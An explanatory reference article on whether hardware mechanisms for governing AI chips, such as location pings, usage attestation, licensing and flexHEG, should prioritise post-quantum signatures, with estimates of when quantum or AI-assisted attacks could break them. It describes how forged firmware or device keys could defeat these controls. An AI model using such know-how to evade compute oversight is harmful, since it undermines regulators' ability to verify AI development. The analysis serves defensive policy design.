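# Should post-quantum readiness be a design priority for AI hardware governance?

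## AI chip governance, its cryptographic keys and the quantum threat

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. Governments that want some oversight of AI development have taken an interest in these chips because they are physical objects that can be counted, while anyone can copy a model or a dataset and send it abroad in an afternoon. The chips also come from a handful of firms, most of them in the United States and allied countries. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, put high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them can leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

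A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to an AI chip that reports, proves or restricts how or where the owner uses the chip. The main published designs rely on digital signatures, which are pieces of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. A large quantum computer could forge the types of signature commonly used today. No such computer exists yet, but chips take years to design and stay in use for years afterwards, and some of their cryptography cannot be changed once they leave the factory. Designers therefore have to decide early how much of a limited budget to spend on signatures that would resist quantum attacks.

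Milder versions of the technology are already in everyday products. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and Google's data centres, where the company can check remotely that nobody has compromised its chips.

### What the mechanisms do

The simplest job is to report where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. A "landmark" server at a known location pings the chip, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the delay limits how far away it can be. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus puts the speed of an internet ping at about two-thirds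 that of light, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, mainland China is well outside that range. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version with several landmarks, each of which checks that the reply is signed with a key unique to that chip, since otherwise any computer in the right place could answer.

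This is the mechanism closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in early December 2026, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and to notify the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced on 30 November that it would make some overseas cloud providers use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

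Usage attestation concerns what a chip has been doing. An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs, which a remote party can check. Suppose a law requires developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, as a US executive order did until it was revoked in January 2025. A meter on each chip could record clock cycles or a similar indicator, and a security module could sign the reading with that chip's own key. The regulator would then add up the signed readings instead of taking the developer's word.

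Licensing lets a chip run at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, a small signed file that permits, for example, a fixed number of operations. Once the chip uses up this allowance, it slows down or stops until the owner obtains a new licence. Each licence is tied to one chip and has a serial number, so an owner cannot copy it to a second chip or load it twice. Intel already sells a comparable product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks paid features on its processors.

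The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a three-part study, describes two components: a Guarantee Processor that monitors what the accelerator does and checks it against agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure that reveals physical tampering or disables the hardware in response. For example, two rival states might agree to cap the number of operations used to train any model. The Guarantee Processors in each country would count the operations and issue a signed certificate that a run stayed under the limit, without disclosing anything else about the model. The rules can change later if enough of the parties named in advance approve the update. FlexHEG is still some way off, since it and licensing both need on-chip metering, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a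 study that sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility, placed among those that still require research and development.

### From power-on to a verified report

The signatures in these schemes form a chain, and it is easiest to see by following one chip from the moment power reaches it.

The processor starts by running boot code that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. This code and a few keys set at manufacture usually make up the root of trust, the small part of a chip that everything else relies on for security. The boot code loads the firmware, the low-level software that runs the rest of the chip, from memory that an owner might be able to rewrite. Before letting the firmware run, the boot code computes its hash (a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes) and checks the accompanying signature using a public key in the root of trust. The manufacturer,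 or whatever authority approves the software, keeps the matching secret key, which is used to sign firmware. Chips with rollback protection also compare the firmware's version number with a stored one, which requires no public key, and reject anything older so that an owner cannot reinstall a genuine release with a known flaw.

The firmware then hashes the next layers of software, such as the drivers and the program that keeps the usage count, and stores the results where later software cannot overwrite them. This step, called measuring, requires only hashes.

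A regulator's server, the verifier, then requests a report. The server and the chip open an encrypted connection and agree on a temporary session key, a public-key step that protects secrecy but not authenticity. The server sends a fresh random number. The chip combines that number with its measurements and usage total, then signs the whole message with its device identity key, a secret key unique to that chip. Signing is also a public-key step. The random number prevents anyone from recording a good report and reusing it later.

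The server then checks the signature against the chip's public key. A public key alone doesn't show what kind of device holds it, so the server also checks a certificate, signed by the manufacturer with another key, confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Both checks use public-key cryptography. Petrie and Aarne mention that the server could use a lookup table of known keys instead of a certificate, an option Nvidia supports for data centres cut off from the internet. Finally, the server compares the measurements with a list of approved software, which requires no cryptography.

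A licence passes along the same chain in reverse. The regulator signs it, and the chip verifies the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot modify. O'Gara and colleagues note that this closely resembles Secure Boot, the firmware check on ordinary personal computers.

### What a quantum computer would break

Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor N into those primes can work out the secret key and sign as its owner. At the common size of 2,048 bits, N has up to 617 decimal digits, and nobody has published a way to factor it on ordinary computers in a useful amount of time.

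In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to factor a number N, the product of two primes, on a quantum computer. The method starts with a number a that shares no factor with N. When the powers a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N, the remainders repeat after some number of steps r, called the period. An ordinary computer has no quick way to find r when N is large. A quantum computer can process a superposition of many exponents, then apply an operation called the quantum Fourier transform so that the period can be worked out from the measured result. The rest is simple arithmetic. If r is even, the greatest common divisor of a^(r/2) − 1 and N is usually one of the primes. Otherwise, the calculation is repeated with a different a. For example, with N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, so r is 4. Then a^(r/2) is 7², which leaves remainder 4, and subtracting and adding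 1 gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

The same method breaks elliptic-curve keys. The public key is a point Q, made by adding a fixed point G to itself d times, where d is the secret. The sum xG + yQ stays the same when x rises by d and y falls by one, so d defines a two-dimensional period, which Shor's algorithm can find.

Running the algorithm on real keys requires a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, one large and reliable enough to break today's public-key cryptography. The break date is the date from which some attacker can forge signatures made with today's public-key algorithms, by quantum or other means. An attacker would need only the public key, which is not secret, and would not need access to any chip.

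Some keys would be far more useful to a forger than others. The firmware signing key would let an attacker run any software on every chip that accepts it, including software that reports whatever total the owner likes. The licence provider's key would let an attacker forge licences, and the manufacturer's certificate key would let them create credentials for chips that do not exist. Each of these is a fleet-wide attack, meaning that it works on every chip trusting the same key or design. A device identity key would compromise only one chip. This difference matters if early quantum computers are slow. *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) reports an estimate of three days to break a 2,048-bit RSA key. At that pace, one machine would need almost twenty years to collect device keys for 2,400 chips, the number in one smuggling case that CNAS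 recounts, but only three days to obtain the firmware signing key.

Shor's algorithm has no period to find in symmetric encryption, in which both sides hold the same secret, or in hash functions. The best general quantum attack on them is Lov Grover's 1996 search method, which finds one item among 2ⁿ in about 2^(n/2) steps. Against the standard cipher AES with a 256-bit key, it needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, most of which must run in sequence. Designers who want more security margin can use a longer key.

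Post-quantum cryptography consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out which existing standards are vulnerable and what should replace them. Four algorithms matter for chips.

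- ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a session key. It is lattice-based, which means that its security rests on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions.
- ML-DSA, also lattice-based, is the general-purpose signature.
- SLH-DSA is a hash-based signature, secure as long as its hash function is, at the price of bulkier signatures.
- LMS, an older hash-based signature, requires the signer to keep a strict record of one-time keys and never use one twice, which suits a manufacturer that signs firmware a few times a year on a guarded machine.

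On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is highly theoretical. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers called it "galactic" and estimated that it would require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel still advised combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. For signatures, this means a hybrid scheme that uses two different algorithms and requires both signatures to be valid.

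### Forging signatures and reading old messages

Forgery becomes possible only once a quantum computer can break the keys, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and read it when a machine can recover the session keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, says that adversaries are already recording traffic for this purpose, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Much of the urgency in public discussion of quantum computers comes from this risk of later decryption, but forgery is the greater threat to chip governance.

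Suppose the chip in Malaysia answers a landmark server in March 2027 and the break date falls in 2034. Anyone who recovers the chip's key in 2034 can forge the 2027 reply perfectly, but the forgery is useless because the server made its check seven years earlier and will not accept the same random number again. Decrypting a recording of the exchange would reveal only that the chip was in Malaysia in 2027, which the regulator already knew. But the same person can also sign a new reply from a small computer in Malaysia while the real chip trains models in a country that should not have it, so from then on the location check no longer proves where the chip is.

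A designer who replaced every vulnerable signature the day before the break date would therefore be no more exposed to forgery than one who had replaced them years earlier. Secret messages, by contrast, should already be protected. But signatures built into hardware may be difficult to replace. On 2 December 2026 the NSA wrote that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "present additional challenges" because their algorithms may be hard to update during a device's life (quoted in The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). If a chip's fixed boot code can check only RSA signatures, the practical deadline for changing it is the day the design goes to the factory.

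Secrecy still matters to some extent. In flexHEG, chips that work together send one another session keys encrypted under public keys, and an eavesdropper who stored that traffic might one day use a quantum computer to extract model weights from it. Developers would have good reason to object, although nobody could use the stored traffic to cheat on a rule. Old records are more of a problem, because if inspectors in 2036 rely on usage logs that chips signed in 2028, a forger could by then fabricate a log and backdate it. Depositing a hash of each log with the verifier when the log is signed is a simple way to prevent this.

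### Readiness levels and design priority

"Quantum-ready" can describe very different chips. The scale below is this reference's own and has no standing as a standard.

| Readiness level | What the chip has | What an attacker could forge after the break date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No provision | Firmware, reports and licences |
| 1 | Room to change algorithms later | The same, unless an upgrade arrives in time and reaches the vulnerable part |
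| 2 | Fixed boot code that checks a post-quantum signature | Reports from individual chips and the certificates behind them |
| 3 | Device identity and attestation also post-quantum | None of these, provided the new algorithms hold |

Level 1 corresponds to cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without replacing the system that uses it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, called agility the real measure of readiness. That seems right for a website, but it overstates a chip's readiness, because agility in the firmware does not help boot code that cannot be updated. On a level 2 chip, whose boot code will still accept only genuine updates, a licence check can move to a new algorithm if it runs in firmware, but not if the designer has built it into fixed circuits.

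Making a feature a design priority here means giving it a claim on scarce resources: chip area, engineers' time, outside review and the attention of politicians who may legislate on chips only once. Merely including it means taking it when it requires few of these resources, for instance as part of a security block that the designer was going to use anyway. Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG study treats quantum resistance as a feature to include. It is not among their 25 numbered design goals, which extend to compatibility with cooling systems and standard racks. It appears later, in a list of desirable properties for the Guarantee Processor, whose public-key cryptography should be "ideally quantum secure". Anyone arguing for a higher priority would have to show that something else on the list should give way.

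The case rests on five premises.

1. Dependence: the mechanism depends on keys that a quantum computer could break.
2. Timing: a break may come within the governance window, the period in which the mechanism must work for its policy purpose to be served.
3. Addition: the break would add materially to the dangers that the mechanism already faces.
4. Repair: nobody could repair the mechanism cheaply afterwards.
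5. Cost: prevention now costs less than the expected loss.

Post-quantum readiness is justified if C < p × L. C is its cost, including the value of whatever the same engineers would otherwise have built. p is the probability that quantum computers first become able to break the mechanism's keys within the governance window. L is the extra loss if they do, after subtracting what attackers could have achieved anyway and what a later upgrade would save. If the mechanism does not depend on breakable keys, L is zero and readiness is not justified. A feature that costs almost nothing can meet the condition even when p is very small, so including post-quantum readiness is much easier to defend than making it a priority.

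### How far the mechanisms depend on breakable keys

Proposed designs for AI chip governance depend on digital signatures. In O'Gara and colleagues' design, chips sign their location replies and usage readings, and licence providers sign licences. One licensing design in Ansari's survey spreads thousands of tiny blocks across the chip, each with its own circuit for checking elliptic-curve signatures and a public key in permanent memory. In flexHEG, signatures authorise every update and back every certificate. However, a policy can survive the loss of a key if something else can perform the key's function, which is possible for some purposes.

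Physical inspection is the obvious way to check on chips without relying on public-key cryptography, because an inspector can count the processors in a rack. The Chip Security Act would accept site inspections, sworn company declarations or pings, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents on-site audits as the option for data centres with no internet connection. Nvidia says it will check customers' sites after delivery.

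Chips can be moved between inspections, however. According to CNAS, the smuggler of the 2,400 chips ordered them through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A server, by contrast, can ping a chip every hour. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the available methods and favoured a centralised ping system with physical inspections to follow up its leads, partly because pings cost less and scale better as the number of chips grows. It also warned that all location checks have serious shortcomings. If the cryptography behind the pings were broken, inspections could still support location rules, but they would cost more and leave gaps between visits.

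Some monitoring requires no mechanism on the chip. Cloud companies keep billing records, and a large training run draws a lot of electricity for a long time. Ansari rates both sources as usable today. However, billing records don't cover chips that a developer owns, and power readings alone are not enough to distinguish an AI training run from a climate simulation.

Symmetric keys are a more interesting substitute because they would keep the ping without leaving it vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. The manufacturer would place a different secret in each chip and give a copy to the verifier. The verifier would send its random number, the chip would return a hash of that number and its secret, and the verifier would compute the same hash and compare. This method would suit the arrangement CSET recommends, in which one certified third party runs all the servers.

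Anyone who can check such a reply can also fake it. A regulator that holds the secrets could fabricate evidence against a company, and a thief who copied the regulator's database could impersonate every chip in it. The scheme fails between rival states, because neither would accept a certificate that the other could have written. Petrie and Aarne face a smaller version of this problem in flexHEG. For speed, each chip encrypts its outgoing data with one symmetric key that all the recipients share, so a single compromised recipient could impersonate the sender. They propose that the sender occasionally sign with its private key, which again requires public-key cryptography.

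A third line of work drops the device key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a processor by its physical peculiarities, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. They were worried about owners extracting keys from chips, not about quantum computers. The method would help with both problems if it worked across a large fleet, but small tests cannot establish that.

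None of these substitutes works for the boot code. A chip that checked its firmware with a symmetric key would have to contain that key, and if the whole fleet shared it, one owner who extracted it could approve firmware for every chip. Giving each chip its own key would avoid this, but the manufacturer would have to prepare every release separately for each chip. And if the firmware can read the secret used for location replies, forged firmware can copy that secret to a computer in Malaysia, which could then answer the quantum-proof ping in the chip's place. Dependence on public-key cryptography is hardest to avoid in firmware signing, where a compromised key affects every chip at once.

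Location reporting therefore depends only partly on cryptographic keys. Licensing and flexHEG certificates between parties who distrust each other depend on them almost entirely, because an inspector can find a chip in a building but cannot stop it from running. Policy may be moving toward licensing. The Chip Security Act would only show where processors are, but Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman who co-sponsors it, told reporters that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence to operate.

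## When today's public-key cryptography could fail

For a chip whose design starts in 2027, it is sensible to plan for today's public-key cryptography being broken between 2029 and about 2045, with roughly even odds of a break by 2040. Both dates are uncertain. Nobody has built a quantum computer nearly large enough, and some experts doubt that anyone will, but the size such a computer would need has fallen more than twentyfold since 2019. In December 2026 the US government disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Attackers might therefore be able to forge signatures without a quantum computer.

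### How large a quantum computer would need to be

Physical qubits, the hardware elements that store quantum information, are unreliable. Most estimates assume one error in every thousand operations, while Shor's algorithm needs billions of operations to go right. Engineers plan to protect each piece of information by spreading it over many physical qubits, which together form a logical qubit, and constantly checking them for errors. To estimate the resources an attack would need, researchers count the logical qubits and the Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive logical operations that largely determine the run time. They then use both counts to estimate how many physical qubits a particular kind of hardware would need.

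In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to 897,864 qubits, with a run time of under a week. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, list the same hardware assumptions for both estimates: an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a microsecond for each round of error checking, and a flat chip on which qubits interact only with their neighbours. Much of the reduction in qubits came from better arithmetic. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher had found a way to factor with about half as many logical qubits as the key has bits. Their method took far more gates, but Gidney made it practical.

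Elliptic curves matter at least as much for chips, which often use them for signatures. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) mentions firmware updates and secure boot among the functions that rely on these curves. Designers like the curves for their short keys, but the short keys also make them easier for a quantum computer to break. The team, mostly from Google, estimated in March 2026 that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could recover a 256-bit key in 18 to 23 minutes, assuming the same error rate as Gidney. To avoid helping attackers, they withheld their circuits and instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that they have a circuit of the stated size for the main step without seeing it. In June, other researchers published an open design for that step that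 needs comparable resources.

The logical resources needed for an attack are still falling. Google's faster version needed 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) starts from a recent design by Häner and colleagues that uses almost the same number of qubits but only 39.3 million gates. It divides the attack into 102 shorter runs. The largest run, measured as qubits multiplied by gates, is 3.87 times smaller than the run in the original design, but the total work is almost nine times greater. A smaller run can tolerate a higher error rate, so this tradeoff might suit an attacker with an early, imperfect machine.

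Two other teams get much lower qubit counts by assuming different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the company Oratomic, describes a computer made of individual atoms that laser beams hold in place. The beams can move distant atoms together, which allows denser error-correcting codes than a flat chip does. But the computer would be slow, because each round of error checking takes about a millisecond. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) comes mostly from researchers at Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits. These are superconducting circuits that need less error correction because they strongly suppress bit flips, one of the two basic kinds of qubit error.

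| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Run time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting, 0.1% error |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | 897,864 | Under a week | Superconducting, 0.1% error |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Superconducting, 0.1% error |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days | Neutral atoms, 0.1% error |
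| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Neutral atoms, 0.1% error |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, 0.05% phase-flip error, almost no bit flips |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About 1 hour | Cat qubits, 0.05% phase-flip error, almost no bit flips |

The smallest machine in the table may not be the easiest to build. Its design, with 22,593 qubits, requires cat qubits that go about a hundred years between bit flips, and Pappalardo and colleagues concede that even two months is far beyond anything measured so far. If each qubit flipped about once an hour, the machine would need roughly 45,000 qubits. Babbush and colleagues raise a similar objection to Pinnacle, another 2026 design, which would factor RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits.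 Each qubit must connect to ten others, and the machine would run for nearly a month. They think a plain chip with half a million qubits is probably more feasible.

Superconducting quantum computers may also need more qubits than the headline figures suggest. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) replaces the usual assumed error rate with rates measured on superconducting hardware. The median requirement for breaking RSA-2048 is then about 4.6 times higher than the conventional figure, and the top of the 90 per cent interval is about forty times the bottom. The interval is wide because the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit rises steeply as the error rate approaches the level at which error correction stops working. A modest improvement in hardware error rates could therefore greatly reduce the number of qubits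 needed.

A quantum computer's run time matters to a chip designer as well as its size. A machine that takes three days per key would need almost twenty years to break the RSA device keys of all 2,400 smuggled chips. If the chips signed with a 256-bit elliptic curve instead, a machine like the one Babbush and colleagues describe would need only 30 days, at 18 minutes per key. The atom-based machine Cain and colleagues describe would need about 66 years, at ten days per key. Whether device keys stay safe for a while after the first firmware signing key is broken depends on which hardware matures first.

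Longer keys of the same type would delay failure only a little. Żarski and colleagues estimate that breaking 3,072-bit RSA takes 2,043 logical qubits, compared with 1,399 for 2,048-bit RSA. Babbush and colleagues' circuits need roughly 4.5 logical qubits per bit of an elliptic-curve key, so breaking a 384-bit curve would take about 1,700.

### The machines that exist

Today's quantum computers have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, according to Żarski and colleagues. Cain and colleagues report that neutral-atom experiments have shown error-corrected computing on up to 500 qubits. In a separate experiment, researchers trapped 6,100 atoms but did not compute with them. Another group made 360,000 laser traps but has not yet put atoms in them.

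Going from 500 working qubits to 26,000 is a roughly fiftyfold increase. The builders would also have to combine features that so far exist only in separate experiments, and run error checks in less than the several milliseconds they took in recent work. A superconducting machine would need half a million qubits, more than a hundred times as many as any of these machines has. None of this looks achievable within a year or two, which is the main reason not to forecast a quantum break before 2029.

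Babbush and colleagues argue that the gap may not close in public or at a steady pace. If they are right, a chipmaker cannot safely wait for a milestone before acting. Progress comes in jumps, as a team solves one scaling problem and then the next. A team that solved them all before attacking even a 32-bit elliptic curve might need little further time to reach 256 bits. Laboratories also have good reasons to keep their best results quiet, and latecomers may catch up by stealing designs. Babbush and colleagues even say that a public attack on a 32-bit curve might mean the move to post-quantum cryptography had already failed. They wrote to alarm cryptocurrency holders, who can at least change their software. A late warning would help a chipmaker even less, because chips take a long time to design.

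### Forecasts and deadlines

Public forecasts of the break date are much vaguer than the engineering estimates. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* reports that some experts see a significant chance of a capable machine between 2029 and 2031. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, refers to possible quantum attacks on 256-bit elliptic curves "over the next few years". Opinion was more relaxed in June 2025, when ScienceAlert's *Quantum Computers Pose a Grave Risk to The Future. Here's Why* reported that most experts thought the break was ten to twenty years away or well beyond, a minority expected a breakthrough soon, and an equally significant minority expected none.

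| Who holds the view | Published | Expected date | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experts, in The Korea Times | December 2026 | 2029–2031 | "Significant chance", no figure |
| Cybersecurity experts, in Hindustan Times | December 2026 | Next few years, for 256-bit elliptic curves | None ("might") |
| Most experts, in ScienceAlert | June 2025 | About 2035–2045, or well beyond | None |
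| A sceptical minority, in ScienceAlert | June 2025 | Never | None |

The more recent forecasts predict earlier dates, as the new resource estimates would suggest. But the sceptics doubt that anyone can build a large, reliable machine at all, and an algorithm that needs fewer resources answers only part of that doubt. None of these views comes with a probability, so a designer who needs one has to rely on their own judgement.

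Migration deadlines look more precise, and people often mistake them for forecasts. Google aims to migrate by 2029. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a US executive order of June 2026 requires organisations to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. The order also gives agencies until 2035 to finish. Britain's milestones are 2028 for a plan, 2031 for the most urgent systems and 2035 for everything, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

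These dates are when defenders want to have finished the transition, which is earlier than when they expect a break. Dustin Moody, a NIST cryptographer, told The Korea Times that past transitions took 10 to 15 years, so someone who expected a break in 2040 would still want to start now. A 2031 deadline is also reasonable if the chance of a break by then is one in ten.

A sudden change to a deadline is more informative. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, had also been aiming for 2029. On 2 December its chief executive, Matthew Prince, brought the date forward to 2027, with most critical systems due by the end of March. WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* quotes him as saying he acted on "new information". That information apparently came from AI companies.

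### Attacks that need no quantum computer

The best known way to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number on ordinary computers takes about 2¹¹² operations. Faster hardware will not make this practical soon, but better mathematics could, and AI systems have become good at mathematics. Their only public success against RSA so far came in September 2026, when the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used the company's model Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. The work took ten days and thousands of chips, and according to The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, it produced no faster method for attacking modern keys.

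On 28 and 29 November, a rumour spread on social media that an American AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048. Elon Musk said he had heard it from a few people, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into it. No laboratory claimed such a result, and the Financial Times reported that nobody had broken RSA-2048. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, told The Business Times that the finding did not appear to be about RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published its theoretical attack on lattice problems, which seemed to explain the rumour.

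Two days later, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had revealed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The US agencies did not identify the systems. After consulting the companies, they concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to obtain similar capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

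The NSA's notice on the same day was more alarming. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved algorithms, including some that companies widely use to sign software. However, Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not say anyone has broken or weakened those algorithms. It even allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. An agency that knew of a general attack on RSA requiring little computation would hardly recommend a slightly longer RSA key, although the advice is compatible with an attack on shorter keys or on elliptic curves.

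The more specific claims all come from people who spoke to the press. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, and would not name the companies involved. Prince said he had attended a private briefing on "serious things" but could not share details. When asked which systems were affected, he advised treating everything that uses RSA or elliptic curves as affected. Profile's *В Белом доме призвали ускорить переход на постквантовую криптографию после открытий ИИ-компаний*, a Russian account, sensibly interprets this as advice about managing risk rather than confirmation of a break.

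British officials reacted more calmly. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the American advisory discussed a threat to "certain forms of cryptographic systems". He repeated the existing deadline of 1 January 2031 for the most important work and recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, was slightly more urgent, telling reporters that organisations must meet the deadlines "because of the new discovery", but he did not bring any date forward either.

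There is no public evidence that anyone can forge a signature an AI chip would accept. But the official reassurance covers "immediate and widespread" threats, and an attack that is neither could still undermine chip governance. The 2¹¹² operations needed to break RSA-2048 are about fifty million times the 10²⁶ operations that the revoked US executive order set as its threshold for reporting a training run. If a new method reduced the exponent from 112 to 90, the attack would require about as many operations as twelve such runs, though the two kinds of operation are only roughly comparable. That is far more computation than a criminal would use to steal a bank customer's password, but a state that wanted to run unapproved software on every chip of a certain model might well use it to break one firmware signing key.

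An attack that runs on ordinary computers could also come with less warning. A quantum computer takes years to build, and rivals can watch for some of the signs, but a mathematical method can pass from one laboratory to another in an email. If the method needs little computing power, a forger can use it on thousands of device keys at once. It might also break only one of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, whereas Shor's algorithm breaks both.

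New mathematics can also break post-quantum algorithms. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key exchange, with an algorithm that runs on an ordinary computer. HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, had passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation before its designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, after a published attack roughly halved the block size, which is the size of the lattice problem an attacker must solve. The work required grows exponentially with block size, so halving the block size reduces the work to about the square root of the original. NIST had not standardised either scheme, and the NSA's December guidance leaves the approved lattice standards in place. Still, a designer who switches to a new algorithm because AI may defeat the old one should ask how well the replacement would withstand the same scrutiny.

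In the condition C < p × L, p counted only quantum breaks. A non-quantum attack on RSA or elliptic curves would do the same damage, so p should also include such attacks, but only those the post-quantum replacement would survive. Spending on the replacement gains nothing if the same discovery breaks both the old and new signatures.

### Three yearly chances of a break

To compare a break with other dangers, or with the cost of preventing one, we need a probability. The simplest approach is to assume a fixed chance q that a break occurs in any given year if it has not occurred already. The chance of a break within n years is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table starts at the beginning of 2027 and uses rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent, which are illustrative judgements, not survey results.

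| Yearly chance | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2041 | By end of 2046 | Even odds reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 33% | 2061 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 54% | 64% | 2040 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 79% | 88% | 2033 |

The 2 per cent rate suits someone who gives most weight to existing machines. It implies a two-thirds chance that today's signatures will outlast 2046, which is consistent with the experts who said "well beyond" twenty years and with the finding that measured error rates raise the qubit requirement. It also assumes that the undisclosed discoveries are narrow.

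The best central case for planning is a 5 per cent chance of failure each year, which makes failure as likely as not by 2040. That date is in the middle of the range that most experts gave in 2025. Resource estimates published since then are a reason to move the date earlier, though not by much, because there is still a fiftyfold gap in working qubits.

The 10 per cent rate is based on taking both recent warnings seriously. It implies a 22 per cent chance of a break between 2029 and 2031, which is one fair reading of "significant chance". It also implies a 19 per cent chance of a break before 2029, nearly all of which would have to come from an ordinary attack. The rate is too high if AI companies have found nothing that could threaten RSA or elliptic curves.

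A fixed rate describes the quantum route only crudely, because the yearly chance of a quantum break is close to zero in 2027 and should rise as the machines grow. It fits the mathematical route better, since a discovery could come in any year. The table therefore overstates the danger from quantum computers for a mechanism that only has to work until 2029. At any of the three rates, most of the risk in those first two years depends on what the AI companies told the NSA.

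## How long chip-based governance must hold

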